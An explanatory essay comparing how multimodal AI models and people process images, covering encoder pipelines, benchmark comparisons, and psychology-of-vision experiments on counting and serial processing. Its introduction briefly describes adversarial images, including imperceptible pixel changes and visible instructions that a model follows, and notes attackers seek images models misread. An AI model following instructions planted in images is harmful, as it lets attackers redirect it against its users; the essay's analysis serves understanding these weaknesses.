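# Whether multimodal AI models reason about images as people do, and what the difference means for safety

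## How a multimodal model and a person take in an image

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. Researchers also call these models "vision-language models" or "multimodal large language models". People use them to describe photographs, read charts and scanned forms, and solve visual puzzles. Some also operate computers by working from screenshots.

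A common claim, in its strongest form, is that multimodal models can see and understand images, sometimes as well as people, but reason about them differently. On this view, the models therefore fail where no person would. Users cannot foresee these failures by imagining what they themselves would do, and an attacker who studies a model can build images that trigger them. An adversarial input is one made on purpose to produce a wrong or unwanted response. In an image, it can be a change to the pixels too small for people to notice, or an instruction in plain view that the model follows.

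In their survey *From Perception to Reasoning*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the common claim that models do well at recognising objects and writing captions but badly at problems that take several steps. They attribute the poor performance to a reliance on statistical patterns. They also say that perception is incomplete, which weakens the contrast. Their examples, GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, are now old. Developers give milder warnings in their manuals for current models. Anthropic warns in its *Vision* guide that Claude's counts may be inexact, especially with many small objects. OpenAI's guide to image inputs, which covers GPT-6 Astra, lists rotated text and the positions of chess pieces among its models' weaknesses.

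### From photograph to answer

*ResVision* (2026), a paper from a group called AllSpark, examined how the model Qwen3.8 turns pixels into something a language model can use. One of its test images is a photograph of 1,152 by 750 pixels that includes a left shoe with four white stripes. The shoe is 63 pixels wide. When the researchers asked how many stripes it has, the model answered three.

Before the model runs, software checks the size of the image. Anthropic's system leaves the shoe photograph unchanged but shrinks larger images. According to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, the company's standard tier reduces a screenshot of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels to 1,456 by 819, and an A4 page scanned at 1,075 by 1,520 to 924 by 1,307. Newer Claude models accept that screenshot at full size but still shrink a 3,840 by 2,160 image. Shrinking can make small print illegible. Google's Gemini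 instead gives an image a fixed allowance of 280, 560 or 1,120 units of representation, whatever its dimensions, according to *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026).

The software then cuts the image into square patches. Qwen3.8 uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so the shoe photograph becomes about 3,400 patches. Each patch starts as 768 numbers (256 pixels, three colour values each), and a first layer converts them into a list of numbers of a standard length.

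These lists go into the vision encoder, the part of the model that turns an image into numbers the language model can use. The encoder's core operation is self-attention, which Vo (2026) explains in the introductory textbook *From Pixels to Prompts*. The encoder revises each patch's list using the lists of the other patches, so that each list also carries information about the patch's surroundings. A small module then merges every block of two by two patches into one visual token. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same arrangement of encoder, merger and language model in an earlier member of the family. The shoe photograph becomes a grid of 36 by 24, or 864 visual tokens, each representing 32 by 32 pixels. The scheme recurs in other systems with different numbers. In *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a 448 by 448 image gives 1,024 patches and then 256 visual tokens.

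The shoe is two tokens wide, so its four stripes have to fit into two tokens. *ResVision* measured how much fine pattern survives by fitting linear decoders to rebuild a square of the image from its visual token. The decoders recovered less than half of the variation in patterns that repeated more than 0.77 times per token (about once every 42 pixels), and the shoe's stripes repeat about twice per token. In a second test, the researchers swapped the light and dark bars of a fine grating and compared how the model represented the two versions. After the first layer, the cosine distance between them was 1.42 on a scale from 0 to 2. In the final tokens, it was 0.07. A more elaborate decoder might recover more than a linear one, but the second test uses no decoder and also suggests that fine detail is lost.

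The language model receives the visual tokens and the words of the question as one sequence, with row and column numbers marking where each visual token belongs in the picture. It writes its answer one token at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for each possible next token, p(tᵢ | v, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁), where v stands for the visual tokens and t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁ for the text so far. It then picks a token from that distribution.

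Training determines how well these parts fit together. Qwen's developers first trained only the merger, on about 67 billion tokens of captioned images and similar material, and then trained all three parts together on about a trillion more. Muse Glimmer's developers kept the vision encoder fixed throughout, so the language model has to adapt to the encoder's output and cannot obtain detail that the encoder has dropped.

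Many current models also write a chain of thought, which is text they produce while working towards an answer. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), from Google DeepMind, calls this "thinking mode". Each step becomes input to the next, and the visual tokens stay in the sequence, so later steps can use the image again.

Some models can also alter the image while reasoning. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) introduced this for o3 and o4-mini, which the company has since withdrawn from ChatGPT. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model loads a photograph of a notebook, finds the writing upside down, rotates and crops the image, and reads out a note about finishing a roadmap by 4 February. Each crop goes through the whole pipeline again as a new image, which is why cropping helped with the shoe. An enlarged crop spread the stripes over eight tokens, and the model correctly answered four. Enlarging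 the whole photograph fourfold, without cropping, had the same effect, though it added no information.

Cropping has a drawback because the crop loses its surroundings and its row and column numbers restart from zero. *ResVision* tested whether a patch in a crop could be matched to the same patch in the full picture. The match always succeeded when the full picture was compared with itself, but it succeeded 28% of the time when the crop was an eighth of the original's width and height.

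Newer designs separate vision from language less clearly. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 has no vision encoder. A single matrix multiplication turns patches of 48 by 48 pixels into inputs for the language model, which does all the remaining processing. *From Pixels to Words* (2026) traces this approach back to earlier models named Fuyu and EVE. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) instead turns a 512 by 512 image into 1,024 discrete codes and adds those codes to the language model's vocabulary. In such models it is harder to say where seeing stops and reasoning starts, which complicates any claim that the difference between models and people lies in the reasoning.

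### How a person looks at the same photograph

Human vision is sharp and fully coloured only at the fovea, the centre of gaze. Outside that area it is blurry and nearly colour-blind, as the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) points out in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. A digital image can have the same resolution from edge to edge. So a person and a machine given the same photograph may well be working from different internal images before either starts to reason about it.

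People rarely notice that their vision is blurred outside the center of their gaze, because their eyes jump to a new spot about three times a second. Where they look depends on what they want to know, so someone who wants to count the stripes on a shoe looks at the shoe. In the standard model design, the encoder finishes processing the image before the question has any effect. Tools that let a model crop the image are a slow substitute for eye movements, and a close crop of the shoe can leave out who is wearing it, which a person looking closely at the shoe would still know.

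Attention can also move from item to item, with or without eye movements. People count many objects or follow a tangled line by attending to the parts one after another (serial visual processing), and psychologists can tell from experiments when they are doing this.

People also rely heavily on overall shape. When shown the outline of a cat filled with the texture of elephant skin, they say "cat". Most of the image-recognition networks that Firestone reviewed classified it as an elephant. But when Geirhos and colleagues retrained networks on pictures in which texture did not indicate the answer, the networks relied on shape. They had been able to use shape all along, but their earlier training had never required it.

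### Three meanings of "like humans"

People who say that a model sees "like a human" may mean that it gives the same answers, that it finds the same images hard and makes the same mistakes, or that it reaches its answers by the same process. Counting objects in an image shows how one of these claims can be true while another is false.

*ResVision* placed between 6 and 20 small, clear shapes in a strip ten visual tokens wide and asked the model how many there were. The model was right at least 93% of the time when there were fewer than ten shapes. A person with a moment to count them would be right too.

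The model's accuracy fell to 27% at ten shapes and was zero at every larger number tested. The researchers didn't test people, but it seems safe to say that people's accuracy wouldn't drop so sharply. People take a little longer to count twelve separate shapes than eight, and the eye has nothing that corresponds to a strip of ten tokens.

Now imagine another model, whose errors grow gradually with the number of shapes, much like those of a person who sometimes loses their place. That would be a human pattern of error. The model might still get its number by judging how densely the marks cover the strip, without ever picking out a single shape. *ResVision* contains a real case of arriving at a count without counting: a linear classifier, which only takes weighted sums of the numbers in the ten tokens, got the count right every time. (It also follows that the count was there in the tokens for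 the language model to use.)

A mistake that people wouldn't make is also weaker evidence than it seems that a model works differently from people. While the language model counted step by step, the peak of its attention moved along the strip by roughly one column of tokens per number, like a finger moving along a row. With 18 shapes packed into 12 columns, the peak reached the tenth column at the count of fifteen and stayed there. Attention peaks are a rough guide to what drives a model's output, but if this reading is right, the model was doing something fairly close to what people do and still failed in a way that people don't.

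### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance from competence. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) defines performance as observed behaviour, such as a test score, and competence as the general ability the test is meant to measure. Either can be present without the other. In the paper's experiments with grid puzzles, accuracy overstated models' competence when the puzzles were given as text and understated it when they were given as images.

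Firestone argues that comparisons of people and machines have mostly ignored the distinction between competence and performance, which psychologists who study infants and animals learned long ago to observe. Babies drop their toys as though they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an unsupported object floating on a puppet stage than at an object resting on a surface. They had the knowledge but lacked the motor control. Observing the distinction can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar, which makes it more credible that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

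For machines Firestone proposes three ways to equalise conditions:

- **Give the machine human limits.** Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the retina in front of image classifiers and then altered a picture of a cat until the classifiers called it a dog. The alterations that survived the retina looked doglike to people as well, and people who saw the picture briefly also said "dog".
- **Give people the machine's limits.** Classifiers confidently label certain patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle". Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the classifiers' own labels, and people agreed with the machines more often than chance would predict.
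- **Fit the task to each.** People recognise an object from a small cut-out down to a critical size, below which they suddenly fail, while networks seemed to decline gradually. But the cut-outs had been selected for people. With cut-outs selected for networks, Funke and colleagues found the same sudden drop in the networks.

One difference between people and networks remained after all this. Kim and colleagues trained nine networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same, and all nine stayed at or near chance. On one version of the problem, people needed six examples, while the best network had learned nothing measurable after a million. Blurred eyesight could not explain the gap, and neither could the answer options, since people and networks chose between the same two. Firestone concludes that this difference is fundamental.

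All of these networks were image classifiers from before 2020, so the findings don't transfer to current multimodal models, though the method does. Some of the old constraints are gone, since a model that answers in free text can say "this looks a bit like a crossword puzzle", but there are new ones, such as the size limits and the token grid. By Firestone's standard, the miscounted shoe is a failure of performance, because the same model got the right answer once the picture was larger.

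One could object that this standard is too lenient on machines, because a defender can always propose another accommodation. Firestone grants that a future test might overturn even the same-or-different result, and claims only that each fair test leaves fewer superficial explanations. Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, sees a greater danger in judging machines too harshly, because critics tend to compare them with an inflated picture of human ability, a bias Buckner calls "anthropofabulation".

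The distinction between performance and competence matters less for safety than for psychology. An attacker gains just as much from either kind of failure, and misreading a small warning label has the same consequences whatever the cause. The distinction does help developers choose a repair. If a larger image fixes the error, the developer can supply one, but if the error persists under every fair condition, the developer probably has to change the model or its training.

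## How people and current models score on the same visual tasks

The best models of late 2026 read text, interpret charts and judge positions in a flat picture about as well as people. They are much worse than people at counting many objects and at inferring what a scene implies but does not show. Most other results fall in between, and the size of a gap depends heavily on how the testers chose their questions and what they counted as success.

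The human scores need as much scrutiny as the model scores. Some come from twenty paid annotators, some from a few people who also helped decide which questions to keep, and some from older studies done for other purposes.

### Where models match people

Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, ran GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, and five rival models on 55 existing benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). They grouped the results into 34 capabilities. They tested no people themselves, and used the human scores that the makers of the benchmarks had published. These are some of the results, out of 100, ordered from the model's biggest lead to its biggest deficit:

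| Capability | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems with pictures | 92.5 | 78.7 |
| Documents and charts | 92.8 | 89.3 |
| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| Reading text in images | 98.1 | 98.0 |
| Science questions with pictures | 86.8 | 88.6 |
| Locating a described object | 93.1 | 96.2 |
| Spatial reasoning in 3D or across several views | 89.6 | 94.1 |
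| Visual logic puzzles | 81.1 | 87.0 |
| Telling similar things apart | 86.1 | 96.5 |
| Counting | 82.7 | 94.0 |
| Locating a described object in 3D | 73.8 | 95.0 |
| Visual recognition | 77.0 | 98.9 |

All six models beat the human score on documents and charts, and on mathematics. Only GPT-6 Astra matched the human score on two-dimensional spatial reasoning, while the other five scored between 79.3 and 89.1.

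These scores fit poorly with the common claim that models recognise things well but fail at problems with several steps. Compared with people, GPT-6 Astra does best on mathematics and worst on recognition. This partly depends on who the people were, since their score of 78.7 on mathematics problems reflects schooling at least as much as eyesight. On medical images, people scored 45.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored 86.0, but the meaning of that gap depends on whether the people were radiologists or students. People did better on microscope slides, scoring 82.0 to the model's 23.8.

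Rasheed and colleagues deliberately chose benchmarks on which models still had room to improve, so the parity is not due to trivial tests. But many of these benchmarks are public, and the models may have been trained on some of the images.

A test with less familiar material gives a similar result. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, a model looks at about 20 photographs of an apartment's interior and draws the floor plan. Half of the score depends on how much the connections between rooms overlap with the real ones, and another fifth on how many doors each room has. The rest covers the number of rooms and doors, how densely the rooms connect, and orientation. A random plan scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Rotating or mirroring a plan does not lower its score.

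On the leaderboard of late October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 0.586, the same as the human score, and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.497. The exact tie is a coincidence, because people drew plans for only 12 of the 50 apartments. The models did all 50 in sequence and kept a notepad of lessons as they went. It is fair to call Gemini's result "about human level", though human level on this test is far from perfect. Andon Labs fitted an upward trend of 0.04 a month to the leading models' scores, so newer models may well have passed the human score.

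The third case for parity concerns describing a scene. Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI*, used 100 everyday photographs from a standard collection and 100 film stills of complicated social behaviour. They collected 20 descriptions of each image from online workers. Another 50 workers picked the best, and the most popular description of each image became the reference.

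Software scored each description by converting it and the reference into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measuring how closely the two vectors pointed in the same direction. This measure agreed with individual human raters better than the raters agreed with one another.

On the film stills, the four models that predate multimodal language models scored below the four worst-ranked human descriptions. For a still of a boy laughing and yelping as a nurse gives him an injection, a captioning model from 2017 mentioned a boy in a baseball hat and a man. The five later models, the newest of which were GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, scored close to the four best-ranked human descriptions. They did equally well on 100 images that had never been online, so familiarity with famous films does not explain the result.

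A description that is better than the reference scores no higher than one that is equally good, so the measure can show that models have caught up with good human descriptions but not that they have surpassed them.

### Where people are still ahead

In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) found a gap of nearly 40 points between people and the best model they tested. The group, from the companies Scale AI and Elorian, wrote 522 questions about photographs and silent video clips. Each question requires inferring something the images don't show directly, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones or why someone stopped running after a bus.

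Twenty annotators, answering in their own words as the models did, got 93.1% right, while GPT-6 Astra got 53.6%. Gemini 4 Argon has since reached 55.4% on Scale Labs' leaderboard, but both models' scores have a margin of error of about four points, so they don't reliably show which model is better.

Several features of the test might seem to explain the gap, and none of them goes far:

- **Strict marking.** An answer counts only if it meets every criterion that the question's author wrote down. But 71.5% of the questions have just one criterion.
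- **A model as marker.** Claude Opus 5 marked the answers against written references. Two models from other companies agreed with it on more than 95% of a sample.
- **Trouble with video.** GPT-6 Astra received clips as at most 500 separate frames. On still images alone it scored 55.6% and people scored 94.1%.
- **Guessing from the question.** With the images and videos removed, GPT-6 Astra's score fell to 6.6%.

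The scores on questions about people's intentions and social roles need more caution. The annotators scored 89.1% on these questions and GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1%. Guo and colleagues treat the results on beliefs and emotions as agreement with their annotators' judgement rather than the truth about the people filmed. A person from another culture might also lose marks. But the gap was nearly as large on physical and spatial questions, at 94.9% against 53.6%, and culture does not affect the answer to a question such as whether a car fits into a space.

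To let models look again at part of a picture, as an unsure person can, Guo and colleagues ran some of them as agents that could inspect the material over many steps. On 388 of the questions, Claude Opus 5 rose from 30.8% to 51.3%, and the best combination, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex software, reached 59.3%. So part of the gap comes from making models answer in one pass, and for some models it is a large part, but most of the distance to the human score remains.

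*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested more basic questions, whose answers are in plain view. Its 2,876 questions cover things like the text in a speech bubble, the direction a cartoon fox is looking, or the number of objects of one colour. Three ordinary adults had to answer each question correctly and independently. They had 60 seconds and could zoom in, but could not edit the image.

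GPT-6 Astra again scored highest of eight models, at 65.6%, followed by Qwen 3.8-Max at 63.9%. The weakest scored 24.0%. One speech bubble contained the letters "cirto". GPT-6 Astra and three other leading models answered "Grito" (Spanish for "shout") on all three attempts, presumably because one would expect that word in a bubble shaped like an explosion.

These scores use a generous rule called pass@3, which gives each model three tries at a question and awards the point if any one of them is right. GPT-6 Astra's average accuracy on a single try could therefore be anywhere from 21.9%, if it got exactly one try right on every question it solved, to 65.6%, if it got all three right. The single-try figure is unpublished, although it is the one that matters to a user who asks once. Su and colleagues also give no overall human score for comparison, because they used the reviewers' answers only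 to decide which questions to keep.

Two earlier tests had similar results. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) used simple geometric questions, such as whether two circles overlap. *BabyVision* (2026) used 388 questions of the kind that children aged 3 to 12 can solve with little or no language. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*, the best model scored 49.7% at the test's launch in January, while adults scored 94.1%. The article also reports that most leading models did worse than the average three-year-old in a comparison with 80 children.

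Rasheed and colleagues included both tests among their 55 benchmarks, but they report only combined scores for broader groups of tests. There is indirect evidence of progress. Most of the models tested when *BabyVision* launched scored zero at following a line through intersections, while GPT-6 Astra solved 21 of the 25 line-tracing questions in HumanSightBench, though it had three tries at each.

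### Right once or right every time

Under pass@3, a model only has to be right once, but a person who relies on it to read invoices all day needs it to be right every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured both in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 136 elementary tasks in four closely similar versions each, for a total of 544 prompts, 316 of which include an image. Eighteen models answered every prompt six times.

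Suppose that c of n answers to a prompt are right. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, then:

- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), the probability that at least one of k answers drawn from the n is right;
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k), the probability that all k of them are right.

The same six answers to a prompt can score very differently depending on the metric. If a model gets five of them right, its pass@1 is 83%. Its pass@4, the chance that at least one of four answers drawn from the six is correct, is 100%. Its pass^4, the chance that all four are correct, is 5/15, or 33%.

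The strictest measure in the study multiplies the pass^4 values of the four versions of a task, so a model gets full credit only if all 16 of its answers are right. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of single answers right and scored 92.4% on this strict measure. Claude Fable 5.2 got 93.4% of single answers right and scored 73.7% on the strict measure. Both models scored 100% when only one of the 16 answers had to be right.

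Much of this fall comes from requiring all 16 answers to be right. If each answer had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, all 16 would be right only about 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra did much better than that because its mistakes were concentrated on a few prompts, which it repeatedly got wrong. The models also tended to share failures. In one spatial task, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while the other three versions caused almost no failures.

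Every model was less reliable when tasks included images. The nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on the strict measure for text-only tasks, and between 64% and 89% for tasks with images. GPT-6.2 Astra dropped 8 points and Claude Fable 5.1 dropped 46. Longer reasoning did little to improve scores on visual tasks. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high added 42 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only 3 on visual ones.

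The study does not show that people are more reliable than models on such simple tasks. Four people answered the original version of each task once, without calculators or other tools, and were right 90.8% of the time on the tasks that Kelly and colleagues kept. GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher, at 97.8%, although its figure also covers the three variants. Nobody asked people to do the same task four times or to do the variants.

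If a person had an independent 90.8% chance of being right each time, they would get all 16 answers right about 21% of the time. The true rate is surely higher, because someone who understands a simple task will usually get it right again. Even so, three of the four people asked to list the capital letters in a sentence added or left out a letter. The human figure comparable to the model's 92.4% is unknown, but it is probably below 100%.

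### One model, two scores for grounding

Grounding usually means tying a statement or answer to the right place in the image. Rasheed and colleagues reported a grounding score of 93.1 for GPT-6 Astra, close to the human score of about 96. Less than two months later, Su and colleagues reported a grounding score of 31.7% for the same model, its lowest across their seven categories.

Most of the contradiction arises because the two sets of questions test different skills. Rasheed and colleagues treat grounding as the skill of locating things, and list it beside object detection and outlining objects. In Su and colleagues' category, 131 of the 164 questions are about counting, and the other 33 concern what they call abstract concepts. GPT-6 Astra solved 36 of the counting questions and 16 of the others, for a total score of 31.7%. A model can be excellent at finding the woman in the red hat but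 very poor at counting a hundred rings.

The two counting scores are more comparable, but they disagree. GPT-6 Astra scored 82.7 in Rasheed and colleagues' tests and 27.5% in Su and colleagues'. The scoring rule cannot explain the difference, because the model had three tries per question in Su and colleagues' tests, which should have raised its score.

There are better explanations for the models' poor counting. Su and colleagues removed questions that models already answered well, which would have removed most of the easy counting. Some of their pictures also contain very many objects. One published example asks for the number of rings of a certain colour. The answer is 106, and GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121. *ResVision* found that Qwen3.8's counting broke down at ten shapes in a small strip, so large numbers could plausibly hurt other models too. Rasheed and colleagues report that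 GPT-6 Astra counts better with tools, when it can point to each object before adding them up.

The papers do not show how much each of these factors contributes. Rasheed and colleagues do not say which benchmarks went into either of their two scores, and Su and colleagues do not publish results for the questions they removed. Running GPT-6 Astra on those questions would show how much of the difference comes from removing them.

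The ring picture also raises doubt about how easy the counting questions are for people. Su and colleagues say they revised or removed questions that needed extensive counting by hand. Yet three people apparently counted 106 rings in a minute, nearly two a second, and all got the same number. The layout may have made this easy. If not, some of the counting questions are harder for people than the benchmark's description suggests.

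### What choosing easy questions does to a comparison

Suppose a person and a model each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent. A tester who keeps the 900 questions that the person got right, then drops those that the model also got right, is left with 90. On these the person scores 100% and the model scores zero, although they did equally well on the full set. Keeping only the questions that the model got right and the person got wrong would instead make the model look superhuman.

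Real filters are milder than this, because testers usually screen questions with different people, and often different models, from the ones they later compare. But the effect is real, and Kelly and colleagues give a rough measure of it. People correctly answered 80.3% of the group's original 315 tasks. The group then dropped every task that fewer than three of four people had solved, along with others that failed a quality check, and accuracy on the remaining 136 was 90.8%. Most of the rise comes from discarding tasks on which people happened to slip. Bad questions explain little of it, since the reviewer attributed 244 of the 248 original mistakes to the people.

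They also kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. This filter became less effective as new models came out. Sixteen of the eighteen models they eventually tested were released after they had finished collecting prompts, and the best of these rarely failed.

The questions in HumanSightBench passed both kinds of filter, so its scores are the hardest to interpret. Su and colleagues do not say which models they used for screening, what counted as too easy, or how many questions they removed. If GPT-6 Astra was one of the screening models, its score of 65.6% is partly a result of the screening.

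Humanity's Sixth Sense is better evidence of a general gap, because none of its three rules for including a question depends on whether models fail it. Guo and colleagues kept only 522 of 3,466 draft questions and required reviewers to agree unanimously on the answers, which must have raised the human score. But that increase is unlikely to be large enough to produce a gap of nearly 40 points on its own.

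A test filtered for questions that models fail overstates how often a model will misread an ordinary photograph. But it may give roughly the right answer to someone worried about attackers, because an attacker also looks for images on which models fail and ignores the rest. HumanSightBench establishes that such images exist, that any adult would read them correctly, and that several models fail on the same ones, which are the facts that matter for that purpose. In an earlier round of testing, all eight models failed 461 of its questions on every try.

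### Why equal scores do not show equal reasoning

Two observers who each get 90 out of 100 images right may share all ten mistakes or none of them. Equal scores on the floor-plan test can also come from different mistakes, because each score combines six measurements. A person who misses a door and a model that invents a corridor could both score 0.586.

Kelly and colleagues found that tasks that were harder for people tended to be easier for models. Across 19 types of task, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly reversed orders. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Models did poorly at counting objects and reading text in images, which were among the easiest tasks for people. An average over all the tasks would have hidden this pattern. The comparison is rough, since the people answered all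 315 original tasks and the models only the 136 that were kept. The task writers had also chosen every task to make some model fail, which may have distorted the order.

Murlidaran and Eckstein tested more directly whether people and models with equal scores rely on different parts of an image. They covered about a third of each image with a black patch, in three positions, and collected new descriptions from people and models. If covering the left side ruins the description, the describer was relying on the left side. They then checked whether the same patches harmmed the descriptions most for people and for models, and recorded an error when a model matched people much less closely than people match each other.

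By this test, the newest models still sometimes relied on different parts of the picture, although they had almost stopped missing, misnaming or inventing objects. The test is coarse because each comparison uses only three patches. Descriptions with this kind of mismatch had an average similarity of 0.56 to the reference, compared with 0.71 for descriptions with no errors and about 0.41 for those that missed an object. A model can therefore rely on a different part of the picture and still write almost as good a description, so the score alone does not reveal the difference.

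Unequal scores are no better evidence about reasoning than equal scores, since test conditions can hold a model back, as they did Claude Opus 5 in the single-pass version of Guo and colleagues' test. To learn how a person or model reaches an answer, researchers have to collect more than the answer. They can ask for the rule behind it, as they have with the grid puzzles in the ConceptARC benchmark, or change one feature of a picture at a time and measure how accuracy changes, as psychologists do with people.

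## What experiments from the psychology of vision show

In a typical vision experiment, psychologists change one feature of the picture at a time and measure how long people take. Healthy adults get almost everything right, so psychologists learn little from their scores. Someone looking for a red letter among green ones takes about as long with thirty letters on the screen as with four. But if the target is a red square among red circles and green squares, every added shape makes the search slower.

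*I Spy With My Model's Eye* (2025) gives the usual explanation. A single distinguishing feature "pops out" because the early visual system registers it across the whole scene at once. To find a combination of features, people have to inspect the items one at a time. Search time then increases linearly with the number of items, n, as T(n) = a + bn, where a is the fixed time for taking in the screen and pressing a key, and b is the extra time per item. Because a depends partly on how quickly someone presses the key, researchers use the slope, b, to infer how the search works.

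The same method works on a model whose developers keep its internals secret. A wrong answer to a benchmark question about a street scene could come from a failure of perception, reading, general knowledge or reasoning. But when two pictures differ only in whether the shapes overlap, a drop in accuracy must come from the overlap. The method can still mislead, because two systems can respond to the same change in the same way for different reasons.

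### The serial processing hypothesis

*Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (Budny, Ghods and colleagues, 2025) proposes that many of the odd failures of multimodal models occur because the models are bad at examining an image one part after another. Models do write one token after another, but those are steps in a text, not steps through an image. If this is right, models should fail on the pictures that make people slow. Budny and colleagues therefore used human reaction time as a measure of how much serial processing a picture requires, and compared it with the accuracy of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen2.5 VL, all from 2024 or early 2025.

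In the geometry task, people and models saw six small drawings and had to find the odd one out. Five followed a rule, for example that two lines are parallel. The sixth had the same parts, but with two of the relations between them removed. The task tested 37 of these rules, or concepts, with 100 trials each. The simplest concepts take one geometric element to construct and the most complicated take four. As the concepts became more complicated, people answered more slowly and the models made more mistakes. The correlation between human reaction time and model accuracy across the 37 concepts was −0.73.

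In the rotation task, the models had to judge whether two letter-like shapes, one of them rotated, were the same or mirror images. People take longer to answer as the angle increases, which psychologists have long interpreted as a sign that people rotate a mental image step by step. The models' accuracy dropped sharply beyond 75 degrees. Over angles up to 90 degrees, the models tended to be less accurate where people were slower (a correlation of −0.88 between accuracy and human reaction time).

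Human reaction time accounts for about half of the variation in model accuracy across geometric concepts (the squared correlation is 0.73² ≈ 0.53) and about three quarters across angles (0.88² ≈ 0.77, though from only ten angles).

These correlations are strong, but serial processing isn't the only possible explanation for them. Anything that makes a picture hard could both slow people down and cause models to make mistakes. In the geometry task, models tended to make more mistakes on the concepts that people also got wrong more often (a correlation of 0.75), as one would expect if some concepts are harder for everyone. The counting task is better evidence because it includes a change that should help models but make little difference to people.

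### Counting shapes that overlap

Budny and colleagues made 3,200 pictures, each showing one to eight spiky blobs. The blobs were either separate or overlapping by more than half, and either all one colour or each a different colour. There were 100 pictures for each combination of number, overlap and colouring.

People stayed accurate in all four versions, although overlap made them slower and slightly more error-prone. The models were good at small numbers of separate shapes and much worse when the shapes overlapped. Giving each overlapping shape its own colour helped the models considerably but did not reliably make people faster or more accurate.

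Budny and colleagues' explanation is that colours give a model names for the objects, so it can write "the blue one, the orange one, the green one" and keep its tally in the text. Eight identical red blobs have no such names, so the model loses track of them. People don't need names because they can keep track of where each object is.

The researchers then tried three ways to supply the missing steps. Asking for a chain of thought and using models with extra training in reasoning both helped most when the shapes were separate and differently coloured, and the reasoning models got 99.7% of those pictures right. Neither method reliably helped with overlapping shapes. The third was to use OpenAI's o3 with tools to crop and rotate images. It counted separate shapes perfectly whatever their colour and was almost perfect at the rotation task, but it did no better than the ordinary models on overlapping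 shapes.

Budny and colleagues call this causal evidence for their hypothesis, and it is convincing for separate shapes, where adding written reasoning removes the failure. The results for overlapping shapes fit the hypothesis less well. A model can name a blue blob whether or not a green one covers part of it, so if the lack of names were the whole problem, written reasoning should also have helped with overlapping shapes of different colours. Some of the trouble probably arises earlier, in separating one blob from the next.

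### Newer models and the same tasks

Some models can count far more than eight shapes. In *Give the Model a Finger*, Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) showed nine models pictures of black dots and estimated each model's counting range, roughly the largest number up to which it gives the exact answer at least 80% of the time. The range was 3 dots for Grok 4.20, 7 for GPT-5 mini, 20 for Claude Sonnet 5, and 150 for both Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of these estimates are rough (the interval for Claude Sonnet 5 runs from 6 to 50), but the differences between models are too large to be due to chance.

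The models with the longest range also took many steps. Although Jia and colleagues asked only for a number, Gemini 3.7 Flash typically produced 480 tokens of hidden reasoning first, and over 3,000 when there were 150 dots. Photographs were harder than dots. The best model was exactly right 52% of the time on photographs of 8 to 80 objects, and the strongest models were right only about 20% of the time on the most crowded ones.

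Jia and colleagues also gave the models a "finger", a tool that draws a numbered tag wherever the model asks for one. It seldom improved the count. GPT-5 mini, which points inaccurately, dropped from 48% to 18% on the dots. But the tags leave a record of how a model counts, which an answer alone does not:

- **Skipping and double counting.** In crowded photographs, the models that could point accurately missed many more objects than they counted twice. Children also lose their place more often than they count something twice.
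- **Reading the answer off the tags.** When the software secretly deleted one of its tags, Gemini 3.7 Flash tagged the missing object again in 84% of runs. It was evidently using the tags to count, and had not just decorated an answer it already had.
- **Order.** A person who can count gets the same total from either end of a row. Gemini 3.7 Flash did too, as far as its ordinary inconsistency allows one to tell. For the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, reversing the order produced 22 percentage points more disagreement than repeating the same order.

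One current model counts dots roughly the way people do, but a cheaper model from the same company does this far less reliably, so claims about how models count should specify which models they cover.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reference Gap*, refine the serial hypothesis by arguing that models detect the shapes but lose track of which ones they have counted, because a phrase like "the one on the left" can fit several shapes. To test this, they printed a number on every shape and changed nothing else. All five models improved, Claude Opus 4.7 by 6 percentage points and GPT-5.4 mini by about 17. On the pictures without numbers, GPT-5.4 mini had referred to the shapes vaguely, or not at all, in 84.5% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which had usually made up its own numbering or worked row by row, gained only 6 points.

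This fits the result with coloured blobs, since a printed number can serve as a name just as a colour can. It also suggests why Jia and colleagues' numbered tags helped so little. Their models had to place the numbers correctly themselves, which requires some of the skill the numbers were meant to replace.

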